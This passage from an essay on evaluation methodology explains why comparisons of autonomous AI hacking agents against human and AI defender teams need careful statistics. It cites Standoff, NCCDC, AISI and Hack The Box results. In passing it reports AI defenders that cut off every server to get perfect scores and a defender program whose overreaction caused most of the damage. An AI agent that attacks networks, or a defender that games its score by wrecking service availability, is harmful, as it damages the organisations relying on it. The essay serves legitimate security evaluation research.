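The ranking of the defenders can likewise depend on what the organisers reward. *ИИ вышел на киберполигон. На Standoff у хакеров появились цифровые напарники* (Antipov, 2026) describes Standoff, an exercise that the Russian security company Positive Technologies held in October 2026. Teams from banks, shops, telecoms companies and other organisations spent eight hours investigating attacks by people and by AI agents, and had to work out which was which.

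The organisers scored the investigations partly by the damage the attack might do to a business. Complete evidence counted for more when an attack leaked personal data, and speed counted for more when it disrupted equipment. The team NullSec came first because it preserved the most profit for its imaginary company. beCloud won the award for identifying the source of the attacks most accurately but did not finish in the top three.

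Recognising an AI attacker and limiting its damage may be separate skills, since a team can disconnect an infected server without knowing who infected it. But the fact that different teams won the two prizes is weak evidence of this. Luck affects both results, so different winners would be likely even if the skills were closely related. If ten equally good teams had competed and chance had decided both prizes, different teams would have won them nine times out of ten.

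Antipov gives only the teams' placings and awards, so it is unclear how closely their scores on the two measures correlate. He also doesn't report separate results against human and AI attackers, which would show whether some teams did relatively better against one than the other. The quality of the AI agents is also unknown. In a separate Standoff 365 test in September, only 33 of 310 agents completed the whole training attack, so a team that faced one of the other 277 could have looked good at stopping AI without doing much.

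## When defender differences hide or imitate differences between AI agents

Suppose that, averaged over all the blue teams an evaluator might recruit, agent A reaches 50% of its goals and agent B reaches 60%. The evaluator doesn't know these averages and runs a trial to find out which agent is more dangerous. Four teams face agent A and four other teams face agent B, with one run per team.

If the standard deviation is 20 points for the defender effects, 8 for the agent-by-defender interactions and 10 for the noise between runs, the variances are D = 400, I = 64 and E = 100. These standard deviations are assumed, not measured. The variance of the difference between the agents' averages is then 2 × (400 + 64 + 100)/4 = 282, and the standard error is √282 ≈ 16.8 points.

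The typical error is therefore larger than the difference the evaluator is looking for. If the errors follow a normal curve, agent A, the weaker attacker, gets the higher average about 28% of the time. Most of the error comes from which teams happened to face which agent. Two randomly drawn groups of four teams typically differ in average strength by about 14 points.

A significance test would not make this trial reliable. At the usual 5% level, the measured difference has to exceed 33 points to be significant, and only about 9% of such trials would reach that, even if the evaluator knew the true variances. The significant results would overstate the real difference at least threefold, and about one in 17 of them would favor the weaker agent.

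Running each agent ten times against each team, for 40 runs per agent, lowers the standard error only to 15.4 points, and the weaker agent still looks better 26% of the time. If each agent instead faced 40 different teams once each, the standard error would be 5.3 points and the weaker agent would look better about 3% of the time.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference at the 5% level, the evaluator needs many more teams than anyone is likely to recruit. Miller gives a sample-size formula for comparing two models on the same questions. With blue teams in place of questions, and different teams for each agent, it becomes

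teams per agent = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2(D + I + E/m) / (difference to detect)²

With one run per team, the test needs 7.85 × 1,128/100, or 89 teams per agent and 178 altogether. The table also shows the calculations for teams that differ half as much.

| SD of defender effects | Runs per team | Standard error with four teams per agent | Chance that the weaker agent looks better | Teams per agent for 80% power |
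|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 1 | 16.8 points | 28% | 89 |
| 20 points | 10 | 15.4 points | 26% | 75 |
| 10 points | 1 | 11.5 points | 19% | 42 |
| 10 points | 10 | 9.3 points | 14% | 28 |

Halving the spread between defender teams helps more than doing ten times as many runs, but a trial with four teams per agent is still far too small.

### How realistic the assumed spreads are

The nearest well-measured figures are the real standard deviations in hit rates, which were about 17 points among the mostly student participants in Cry Wolf and 14 among the Eindhoven interns without the routine. They suggest that 20 points is somewhat high for teams. These figures describe individuals judging alerts, while an intrusion trial measures how far an agent gets against a whole team. If six such people contributed equally and independently, the standard deviation of their average would be only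 about 7 points. Teams could vary more than that, because they also differ in how well their members share what they know, and one careless first-level analyst can undo the careful work of the other five.

*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* comes closer to the quantity in the model. An automated tool called Lore attacked a network of 37 machines for two hours while a person, a program or nobody defended it. Lore's "Guided" setting stayed close to the fastest route to its target, while its "Exploratory" setting chose machines more at random and had more kinds of action available. Three people with experience in log analysis faced Guided and two faced Exploratory.

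Against Guided, the attack did 74% as much damage on average as it did to an undefended network, with a standard deviation of 17 points. Against Exploratory, the figures were 17% and 3 points. The first standard deviation is close to the assumed 20 points and the second is far below it, but estimates from two or three people are very rough. With three people, the true standard deviation could be from half to six times the measured one.

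The spread among the three people may not reflect skill. Results from a simple program that responded to every alert by a fixed rule varied almost as much from run to run (477 cost units) as results varied between people (497). The program's variation is about 17 points of the undefended damage, so the 10 points assumed for noise may be too low. The 8 points for interaction is the least certain of the three inputs. It was 20 in the earlier example of teams that watched either traffic or machines.

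### Equal agents that look different

The same spread among defender teams that hides a real difference between agents can also make identical agents look different. Suppose the evaluator unknowingly tests the same agent twice under two names, with a different set of four teams each time. Under the original assumptions, the two results will differ by at least 10 points 55% of the time and by at least 20 points 23% of the time.

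The problem gets worse with more agents. If five equally strong agents each face four teams of their own, the top and bottom scores will differ by 28 points on average, so a published ranking of the five would look quite convincing. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, corrects for this by adjusting the significance tests across every pair of models.

Repeated runs with the same teams can make a false difference between agents look statistically significant. An evaluator with four teams per agent and ten runs per team has 40 results for each agent. If the evaluator treats these as independent observations, the calculated standard error will be about 5 points instead of the correct 15.4. Two equal agents will then appear significantly different about half the time, instead of the 5% expected from a test at the 5% significance level.

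Mistakes of this size occur in ordinary tests of language models. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, allowing for the shared passages raised the standard error threefold, from 0.44 to 1.34, which is close to the increase in the blue-team example. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40% to 60% too small.

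### Ten attempts with no defenders

Small samples can mislead even when nobody defends the network. In AISI's tests on "The Last Ones", the newer Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10, but ten attempts per model are too few to conclude that one is twice as good as the other.

By Fisher's exact test, chance alone would divide nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts at least this unevenly 37% of the time, so the difference is far from statistically significant. Mythos Preview would have needed 9 successes against GPT-5.5's 3 for significance at the 5% level.

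*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* warns that Fisher's test is too cautious in small samples and recommends a Bayesian comparison. If we assume beforehand that every success rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely, the results give a 90% probability that the newer Mythos Preview has the higher true success rate. This is useful evidence that Mythos Preview is better, but the size of its advantage remains almost unknown. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about 10 percentage points in GPT-5.5's favour to about 60 in Mythos Preview's.

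With only 10 attempts per model, a single result matters a lot. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that AISI first counted 2 successes in 10 attempts for GPT-5.5 and 3 in 10 for the earlier version of Mythos Preview. Had GPT-5.5's count stayed at 2, the p-value for the later comparison would have been 0.17 instead of 0.37. If the true success rates were 60% and 30%, AISI would have needed at least 40 attempts per model for a good chance of detecting the difference.

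Ten attempts by an AI agent provide less information about its skill when blue teams are defending. If the agent makes five attempts against each of two teams, and lasting differences between teams account for 30% of the variance in the results, the ten attempts provide about as much information as 4.5 independent ones.

### When every agent gets the same score

A very strong or very weak team can also hide a difference between agents, because nearly every run against it ends the same way. Researchers call this a floor or ceiling effect.

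The table extends the earlier example, in which agent B has twice agent A's odds of success against every team. It also shows how many independent runs per agent an evaluator would need for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Defenders | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds | Difference | Runs needed per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 2% | 4% | 2 points | About 1,200 |
| Strong | 10% | 18% | 8 points | About 280 |
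| Average | 50% | 67% | 17 points | About 130 |
| Weak | 90% | 95% | 5 points | About 490 |
| Very weak | 98% | 99% | 1 point | About 2,400 |

Recruiting an elite team to make the trial demanding could therefore reveal less about the agents than recruiting an average team. Results near the lowest or highest possible score also vary little from run to run, so the error bars are small when the trial is least useful for telling the agents apart.

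The Lore experiment shows something close to a floor effect. Each episode's score was the damage from the attack plus the disruption the defender caused by shutting down or isolating machines. On the undefended network, with simulated office workers present, the attacker's Exploratory setting scored 10,875 and its Guided setting 2,883, almost a fourfold difference. With people defending, the scores were 2,875 and 2,956. The defenders kept Exploratory away from most of the machines it would otherwise have reached, and its advantage disappeared. Some damage was probably hard to avoid, because both settings attacked from a machine that the defenders could not touch.

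Five people are too few to show that the two settings were equally dangerous to a defended network, because the standard error of the difference is about 400 units. But that is precise enough to rule out a difference anywhere near the 8,000 units on the undefended network. The difference between the settings therefore depended heavily on whether the network was defended, and an evaluator who ranked them without defenders could not have known this.

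A bad defender also concealed the difference between the attackers. One program, trained by trial and error in a simulator, shut down so many machines in response to false alerts that the disruption it caused made up almost 90% of the total cost. The totals were 14,270 units against Exploratory and 13,205 against Guided, only 8% apart, because they mostly measured the defender's overreaction.

Sometimes the scoring rule itself creates the ceiling. In *Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, 2026), 80 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk defended a simulated network of six machines against an AI attacker that learned during the game. In each of 40 rounds, the attacker chose one machine to attack and the defender one to protect. The score was the share of the data, weighted by value, that stayed safe.

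Since the attacker could take at most one machine per round, even a very poor defender would keep most of the data. If both sides chose at random, the defender would protect 1 − (1/6 × 5/6) = 86% on average. One group of 40 participants protected 85.9%, and the other, which saw less information about the attacker, protected 85.3%. Matching the random figure took some skill in the later rounds, when the attacker had mostly stopped choosing at random. Still, the standard deviation between participants was only about 3 percentage points, which reflects the scoring scale more than any similarity between them.

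Aref and colleagues calculate that a study with 40 people per group could reliably detect only a difference of at least 0.63 standard deviations, and that detecting a difference of 0.3 would take about 175 people per group. In the first example, agents A and B differ by 0.42 standard deviations of a single result, so detecting the difference requires 89 teams.

The average over all 40 rounds also hid a change in which defenders did better. Automated defenders did better than people in rounds 11 to 20 and worse in the other three quarters of the game. The attacker made 66% of its moves at random in the first ten rounds and 8% in the last ten, so the average combined defence against a mostly random opponent with defence against a purposeful one. The differences between people and automated defenders were small, and Aref and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive.

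Hacking competitions can be too hard or too easy to reveal differences in skill. Anthropic entered its Claude models in seven competitions in 2025 and reports that Claude solved none of the challenges in PlaidCTF, a very difficult contest. About 70% of the teams also solved none. Claude therefore did worse than the other 30%, but the result doesn't show by how much.

In a Hack The Box contest for humans and AI, Claude came fourth of eight AI teams. It solved 19 of the 20 challenges, so its placing depended heavily on speed, and the Anthropic researcher responsible for it started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic estimates that Claude would have come first if it had started on time.

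Tests can also hit a ceiling as contestants improve. According to Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, two teams solved every challenge at the company's annual business competition in 2024, three did in 2025 and 15 did in 2026, though the challenges differed from year to year. The number of challenges solved cannot separate those 15 teams. AISI has had the same problem in its tests of shorter hacking tasks, where it limits how much text a model may read and write partly because success rates would otherwise be too high to measure.

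### The 2026 collegiate competition

On 24 and 25 April 2026, AI agents both attacked and defended at the final of the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Ten student teams, each the winner of a regional contest, defended a simulated company network against human professionals. An eleventh team consisted entirely of Claude agents, which worked with little help from Anthropic's staff. Each student team had eight members, while the AI team had up to 32 agents.

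The AI team finished seventh, according to The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), which carries a New York Times report. Dakota State University's *DSU wins National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition title* (2026) lists the top three as Dakota State, the University of Virginia and Western Washington University. The seventh-place finish suggests that Claude defended a network somewhat worse than a typical student finalist.

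However, the eleven teams faced different attackers. One attacker, who blogs as Qweary, writes in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* (2026) that the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each team, and that attackers very rarely touched another group's team. The Star reports that two security professionals, David Cowen and Evan Anderson, attacked the AI team while the others attacked students. Cowen and Anderson relied heavily on Claude Code. Other attackers also used AI agents, including Dan Borges and Qweary, who both attacked student teams.

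Each team's result therefore depended on both its own strength and that of the attackers assigned to it. With eleven results and 22 unknowns, no analysis of the scores can separate the teams' strength from the attackers'. The AI team may have defended better than seventh place suggests if Cowen and Anderson were unusually good attackers, or worse if they were unusually weak or their agents made more mistakes than other people's.

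If groups of attackers differed as much in skill as defending teams do, and the organisers assigned them at random, the better of two defending teams would get the lower score a quarter of the time. The assignments may not have been random, though. Qweary describes the team he attacked as one of the strongest in the competition, yet it finished sixth. UT San Antonio's *Students from the College of AI, Cyber and Computing identify strengths* (2026) confirms that the university's students took that place. They may have been weaker than Qweary thought, or they may have faced better attackers than most teams did. If organisers give the strongest teams the strongest attackers to make a good contest, the scores will differ less than the teams' abilities do.

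As in the 2017 regional contest, the placings also reflect business tasks, so a team could lose places by writing a poor report.

The event is just as uninformative about the attacking AI agents. Cowen and Anderson's agents can't be fairly compared with Borges's, because one pair faced a team of AI agents and the other faced students. Claude also worked on both sides of one of those contests. It might be especially good or bad at catching an attacker that reasons as it does, an agent-by-defender interaction that one contest isn't enough to detect.

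Even attackers who face every team can treat the teams differently. Claude's first defensive competition was an eight-hour qualifier for the western regional contest in February 2025, where it came 10th of 28. Anthropic says it "was not targeted as aggressively as the human teams", so that placing probably overstates its skill, though an outdated software tool also hindered it. In the regional contest in March 2025, Claude came sixth of nine over 16 hours with better tools. Unlike the students, it did not have to defend physical devices such as security cameras. The opponents, the attackers, the tools and the task all changed between the two events, so the apparent decline from 10th of 28 to sixth of nine is not good evidence that Claude got worse.

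The western regional of March 2026 avoided some of these problems. According to Qweary's *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals* (2026), a team of 30 to 40 Claude agents defended the same systems and received the same business tasks as the students. Every attacker attacked every team, which makes the defenders' results easier to compare than those from the national final, provided the attackers put equal effort into attacking each team.

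### Verdicts that change with the people compared

The skill of the people in a comparison can change its result even when everyone faces identical tasks. Hack The Box's March 2026 analysis of its NeuroGrid competition shows this for teams that solved hacking challenges with and without AI. The analysis does not concern defence, but it covers far more teams than any intrusion trial.

The analysis, Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, includes the 120 AI-assisted and 958 human-only teams that attempted at least one of the 36 challenges in 72 hours. For each challenge, the company divided the share of AI-assisted teams that solved it by the share of human-only teams that did, then averaged these ratios. The averages, two of which were given earlier, were 3.2 for all teams, 2.84 for the top 25%, 2.3 for the top 10% and 1.69 for the top 5%. However,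 the best human-only team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32.

So how much AI helps depends on the group of people using it. The limited number of challenges explains part of the fall, and the top group may also be very small. If Hack The Box took the top 5% of each kind of team separately, that group included only about six AI-assisted teams.

Much of the AI-assisted teams' overall advantage came from the larger share of human-only teams that solved nothing. Of the 120 AI-assisted teams, 87 solved at least one challenge, compared with only 441 of the 958 human-only teams. Among teams that solved at least one, those with AI solved 27% of the challenges and those without solved 16%, a 1.7-fold advantage. Some human-only teams with no solves may have looked at one challenge and given up. Whether to include them depends on whether the question is about everyone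 who tries or only people who make a serious attempt.

Where AI appears to help more can also depend on whether evaluators divide the solve rates or subtract them. On the very easy challenges, AI-assisted teams had a solve rate of 42.6% and human-only teams 19.1%. On the easy ones, the rates were 20.1% and 5.9%. The advantage of AI-assisted teams was therefore larger on the easy challenges as a ratio (3.4 times versus 2.2 times), but larger on the very easy ones as a difference (24 percentage points versus 14).

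It is unclear whether AI assistance made teams faster or slower. In the top 5%, AI-assisted teams solved challenges about four times as fast as human-only teams, but IT Brief New Zealand reports that lower-performing teams with AI were 12.5% slower than comparable teams without it. For the overall average, Hack The Box's report puts AI-assisted teams 43% ahead, based on median times for each challenge, while Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* says they were marginally slower. The company may have revised its figures, or the two accounts may use different averages.

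Hack The Box calls the competition controlled, but it controlled the challenges, not who entered or which tools they used. The company sells training for people and AI agents, and the report recommends that companies buy more of both.

A much smaller study shows how strongly a result can depend on a few individuals. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2026) compared ten professionals and several AI agents at finding weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines. The researchers' own agent, ARTEMIS, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. If the researchers had hired only one of the ten, ARTEMIS would have looked better than the human in nine cases out of ten and worse in the other. Even with all ten, the share of comparable professionals it would beat could be anywhere from about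 55% to nearly 100%. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their samples were too small for adequate statistical tests.

Lin and colleagues also explain that the university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would normally have blocked. ARTEMIS found nine valid weaknesses under those conditions. If the staff had enforced their usual rules, they might have stopped it after two, or stopped the professionals first.

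## Ways to separate the agent's effect from the defenders'

### The same teams for every agent

When four teams faced agent A and four others faced agent B, the standard error of the difference between the agents was 16.8 points, mostly because of which teams faced which agent. If four teams each face both agents, with one run against each, the defender effects cancel. With the same assumed spreads, the variance of the difference is then 2 × (64 + 100)/4 = 82. The standard error falls to 9.1 points, and the weaker agent looks better about 13% of the time instead of 28%. For an 80% chance of detecting the 10-point difference, the evaluator needs about 26 teams instead of 178.

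Teams learn between runs, so half of them should meet agent A first and the other half agent B. A balanced order cancels the learning only if the defenders learn equally much from both agents. Massacci, Papotti and Paramitha point out that participants who were hard to recruit can work on a different scenario each time, which makes learning less of a problem. With two practice networks, four teams are just enough for a balanced schedule:

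| Team | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A on network 1 | Agent B on network 2 |
| 2 | Agent B on network 1 | Agent A on network 2 |
| 3 | Agent A on network 2 | Agent B on network 1 |
| 4 | Agent B on network 2 | Agent A on network 1 |

This design needs fewer teams when teams' results against the two agents are more strongly correlated. If r is that correlation, the variance of the difference is 2(1 − r)(D + I + E/m)/n. The assumed spreads imply r = 400/564 = 0.71, which may be optimistic. Kitchenham, Madeyski and colleagues (2021), in *The Importance of the Correlation in Crossover Experiments*, analysed 35 software engineering experiments in which the same people worked under two conditions, and found a typical correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3. If r were 0.25, four teams would give a standard error of 14.5 points, and the evaluator would need 67 teams for 80% power.

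The correlation may be higher in tests of attack agents. Most of those experiments compared techniques that participants had to learn, and Kitchenham and colleagues suspect that too little training may have hidden lasting differences in skill. They consider the design much less risky when people do the same job under different conditions, which is closer to defending a network against two agents. They also recommend running practice sessions until the correlation settles, and reporting it afterwards. In their simulations, estimates of the correlation did not begin to stabilise below about 60 participants, so an evaluator with four teams can report it but can't learn much from it.

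The test is less realistic because the defenders know more attacks are coming. A SOC may go months without a serious intrusion, while a blue team that has just fought one in a test will be looking for the next. Both agents therefore face more alert defenders than they would in the field.

### A reference attack for every team

The same teams can't always face both agents. For example, agent B may come out a year after the test of agent A, when half of the analysts have changed jobs. In such cases, the evaluator can give every team the same scripted attack before its trial and use the scores to adjust the comparison for differences in skill.

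The evaluator can rank the teams by their scores on the reference attack, pair teams with adjacent ranks, and toss a coin to decide which team in each pair meets agent A. Alternatively, the evaluator can adjust the results for the teams' skill. If teams that score 10 points better on the reference attack usually reduce an agent's score by 4 points, the evaluator can add 4 points to the result of an agent that met such a team.

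A reference score reduces the standard error only modestly. If it correlates 0.5 with the teams' average performance, it removes a quarter of the variance between them, so D falls from 400 to 300 and the standard error from 16.8 to 15.2 points. Even a perfect correlation would lower the standard error only to 9.1 points, the same as if the four teams had faced both agents. The reference attack also uses up one of each team's runs, which could have gone to the other agent if that agent was available.

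Adjustment has a further problem in small trials. The standard error is 15.2 only if the evaluator already knows how strongly the reference score predicts results. Estimating this from the same eight teams would raise the standard error to about 17.0, slightly worse than with no adjustment, so the estimate has to come from earlier exercises with more teams. Matching avoids the problem, although paired teams rarely have quite the same strength.

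The reference attack must also work equally well every time, and a malfunction can go unnoticed. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, the attack tool Lore malfunctioned for several rounds, and the researchers at first thought their automated defenders were blocking it. They discovered the fault when a defender program that took no action got equally good results. After that, they started each day by running Lore against an undefended network to check that it could still succeed. They also restored the machines from a saved copy before every episode.

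A scripted reference attack is less realistic than an agent, and some analysts may be especially good at spotting scripts. A reference attack that more closely resembles what the agents do should predict the results better, but the teams also learn more from it. Running it on a separate network limits how much they learn.

### Choosing the panel

Testing every agent against the same teams doesn't remove the agent-by-defender interaction, and neither does using a reference score. In the example of teams that watch either traffic or machines, two equally stealthy agents appeared 20 points apart because three of the four teams watched traffic. An evaluator would avoid this false gap by asking teams about their methods before recruiting them and choosing two of each kind.

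The panel should also cover a range of skill levels. In the earlier example, the agent with twice the odds of success led by 17 points against average teams but by only 5 against weak ones, so the evaluator should report results for each skill group, or stratum, separately.

Reporting results separately for each stratum also lets readers weight the strata to match the organisations they care about, such as those in a country where most SOCs mainly watch traffic. Without weighting, a deliberately balanced panel represents only a population with the same balance.

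Variation within each stratum remains, and it is large when there are few teams. If two teams in a stratum each face both agents once, the standard error of the difference between the agents within that stratum is 12.8 points. The difference between two strata in the agents' gap has a standard error of 18.1 points, so only an interaction of about 35 points or more would be statistically significant. Results by stratum from a small trial can indicate an interaction but can't rule one out.

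### Replaying a recorded attack

An evaluator can also keep one side of the contest fixed. Jayson Grace and Martin Wendiggensen of the security company Dreadnode presented a system for this at a 2026 security conference. According to *Black Hat USA 2026*, a review of the talks, they score an automated defender against what an autonomous attacker verifiably did rather than against a checklist.

The attacker breaks into a live network while the system records the attacker's actions and the resulting logs. The system later replays those logs to a defender at their original pace. Any number of defenders can face the same intrusion, so a difference between their scores can't come from one of them facing an easier attack.

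To compare two AI agents, the evaluator would record an attack by each and show the recordings to the same human teams. This measures how detectable each attack is, but a recorded attacker can't react to the defenders. Suppose an analyst disables a stolen account after 20 minutes. A live agent would look for another way in, or fail, but the recording still shows the attacker using the account at minute 30. Replays can therefore measure whether and when a team recognises an attack, but not whether the team would have stopped it. This limitation matters less for Dreadnode's purpose, because its defender only investigates and recommends remedies.

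Using a single recording per agent is also risky, since it may show an unusually careless or lucky run. Suppose the assumed spreads apply to a detection score, and half of the noise variance comes from variation between the agent's runs. If four teams all watch the same recording of each agent, the variance of the difference is 2 × (64 + 50)/4 + 2 × 50 = 157. The standard error is then 12.5 points, compared with 9.1 for live runs, in which each team meets a fresh attack. Adding teams could not bring it below 10 points. The evaluator needs several recordings of each agent, ideally enough to give each team a different pair, with one recording of each agent.

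### AI defenders as standard opponents

An AI defender can react to an attack, and it costs little to run repeatedly. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 attack several practice networks, first without defenders and then against AI defenders. In one test on a network of 30 machines, the defender cost $1.31 to run. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026), which tests game-theoretic guidance for attacking and defending agents, reports 25 matches for each pairing of teams, far more than anyone could ask human analysts to play.

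The main result in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* is that defenders reduced attacker success to 0–55%. *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches et al., 2026), a follow-up from the same research group, describes this as a reduction "by 0–55%", which changes the best result from a perfect defence to one that had no effect. The original wording is the one to use, but it is too favourable to the defenders. On a network of six machines, the attacker still captured four of the six flags (67%) when the defender protected only one web server.

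The 55% appears to come from an enterprise network of about 20 machines, where the attacker took 6 machines with a defender present and 11 without. The full set of runs is less clear:

| Defender | Machines taken | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| None, first session | 6 | 5 h 4 min |
| None, second session | 11 | 4 h 11 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6 | 12 h 9 min |
| alias2-mini, a smaller model | 11 | 4 h 45 min |

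The attacker also took only 6 machines in one of the undefended sessions, when some workstations crashed. With only one run against each defender, the fall from 11 to 6 could be due to chance, though the attack took much longer, which suggests that Opus 4.6 did slow it. If the gap between the two defending models is real, the choice of "standard" opponent matters as much as having one. In the follow-up's ten runs on an enterprise network, the attacker took between 2 and 12 machines.

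The network can matter more than the defender. The attacker counted as successful in all ten of those runs but in none of ten runs on a military network, whichever hacking group it imitated and whichever of two models defended. A yes-or-no score therefore could not have ranked the attackers on either network. In the original study, the attacker also failed to get into a military network defended by alias2-mini, but alias2-mini had put its blocking rules on its own machine instead of the firewalls. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute the attacker's failure to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

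Some of the perfect defences would be unacceptable in a working organisation. On the 30-machine network, the defenders that reduced the attacker to zero flags used firewall rules that made every server unreachable, and the score did not penalise this. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a penalty can matter. In 23 matches between teams of AI agents, defenders patched a weakness in 54% of cases, but patched one while keeping services fully available in only 24% of cases. An evaluator who uses an AI defender should count the disruption it causes, because otherwise the trial will mostly measure how fast the defender can shut off access to the network.

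### When the software changes

Software defenses can also respond differently from one test to the next. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) used an automated attack tool on a network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial detection product that can cut off suspicious accounts automatically. The product logged 111 containment events in a baseline test on 18 May. Two days later, with the same settings, it logged 991, including types that had not appeared before.

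Microsoft may have changed the product in the meantime, but there are other possible causes. The attack tool varies its route from run to run. Alerts from earlier tests also accumulated, which made the product treat the machines as high-risk and shut down later attacks almost at once. When Prinos and Brush began clearing alerts and risk scores between runs, the next two baseline tests produced 2 and 71 events, which were much lower counts but still far from constant.

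An evaluator who tested agent A on 18 May and agent B on 20 May might have concluded that agent B was much easier to contain. Alternating the agents within each day would spread differences between the days over both agents. AI defenders can also change, and changes to their instructions and tools can matter as much as the model. Dreadnode's defender raised its score from 55% to 75% by revising its own instructions and code over six rounds. The evaluator should therefore keep an AI defender's model, instructions, tools and code fixed throughout a trial.

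### Whether results against AI carry over to people

A perfectly constant AI defender would still be only one defender. It is generous to assume that its interactions with the agents are as typical as those of a randomly chosen human team. Even then, and with unlimited runs, the interaction variance would keep the standard error of the difference between two agents at √(2 × 64) = 11.3 points when the result is generalized to human defenders. Four human teams that face each agent once give a lower standard error, 9.1 points.

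The Lore experiment offers a little direct evidence that the results may not carry over. The table gives the average total cost with simulated office workers present. A higher cost is worse for the defender.

| Defender | Exploratory attack | Guided attack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a fixed rule | 12,157 | 9,525 | +28% |
| Trained program | 14,270 | 13,205 | +8% |
| Program trained with false and missing alerts | 8,597 | 5,812 | +48% |
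| People | 2,875 | 2,956 | −3% |

The Exploratory attack looks more dangerous than the other attack when any of the three programs defends, while the people did about equally well against both attacks. Five people is a very small sample, but the programs still look like poor stand-ins for human defenders, because most of the programs' losses came from their own actions.

Defenders built on language models may resemble people more closely. While defending the enterprise network, Opus 4.6 changed the administrators' passwords but left the factory password on the monitoring system, so the attacker logged in there and read the new passwords in the logs. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compare this to the oversights of human blue teams, which seems fair. But even if AI defenders make similar mistakes, tests against them might not rank attackers the way tests against people would. AI defenders also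 don't get tired, and they may share blind spots with an attacker built on the same model.

A direct check would be to have several agents attack both AI defenders and human teams, then compare how the agents rank against each. Two agents would not be enough, because the rankings would match half the time by chance. With five agents, a complete match would happen by chance only 1 time in 120. Until someone runs this check on the AI defenders in question, they seem best suited to finding large differences between agents cheaply and to deciding which agents are worth testing against human teams.

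### What to report

Readers can judge how much of a result is due to the defenders only if the evaluator publishes the results for each team. The invented scores below, from a hypothetical small trial, show the percentage of goals that each agent reached.

| Team | Members | Reference attack contained after | Met first | Agent A | Agent B | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 analysts, bank | 70 min | Agent A, 3 March | 55 | 85 | +30 |
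| 2 | 4 students | 95 min | Agent B, 4 March | 72 | 60 | −12 |
| 3 | 6 analysts, telecoms company | 25 min | Agent B, 10 March | 30 | 47 | +17 |
| 4 | 5 analysts, hospital | 40 min | Agent A, 11 March | 43 | 48 | +5 |
| Average | | | | 50 | 60 | +10 |

The report should state who the defenders were, including their experience, their usual tools and how the evaluator recruited them. It should give their measured skill and describe the reference attack. It should also give the number of independent teams (four here) and mention whether any of them came from the same company.

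The report should also state which agent met which team, when, and on which network. The 2025 study by Balassone and colleagues is a good model of this. They list the machine and both sides' scores for individual matches, and acknowledge that they did not randomise or balance the order or control how difficult the machines were. For software defenders, the report should give the version, settings and instructions, and say what the evaluator reset between runs. Prinos and Brush recommend listing a product's automatic actions separately and checking its logs against the attacker's own records. In their tests, the product's alerts typically came 8 to 24 minutes after the matching attack actions, which would distort any measure of detection time.

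Finally, the report should give an interval around the difference between the agents, as well as around each agent's score. The four differences in the table have a standard deviation of 17.9 points, so their average has a standard error of 8.9. With only four teams, the 95% interval extends 3.18 standard errors to each side, from −18 to +38 points. Allowing for the order in which each team met the agents widens the interval to between −31 and +51. Agent B scored higher against three of the four teams, but on these results agent A could still be the more dangerous attacker.
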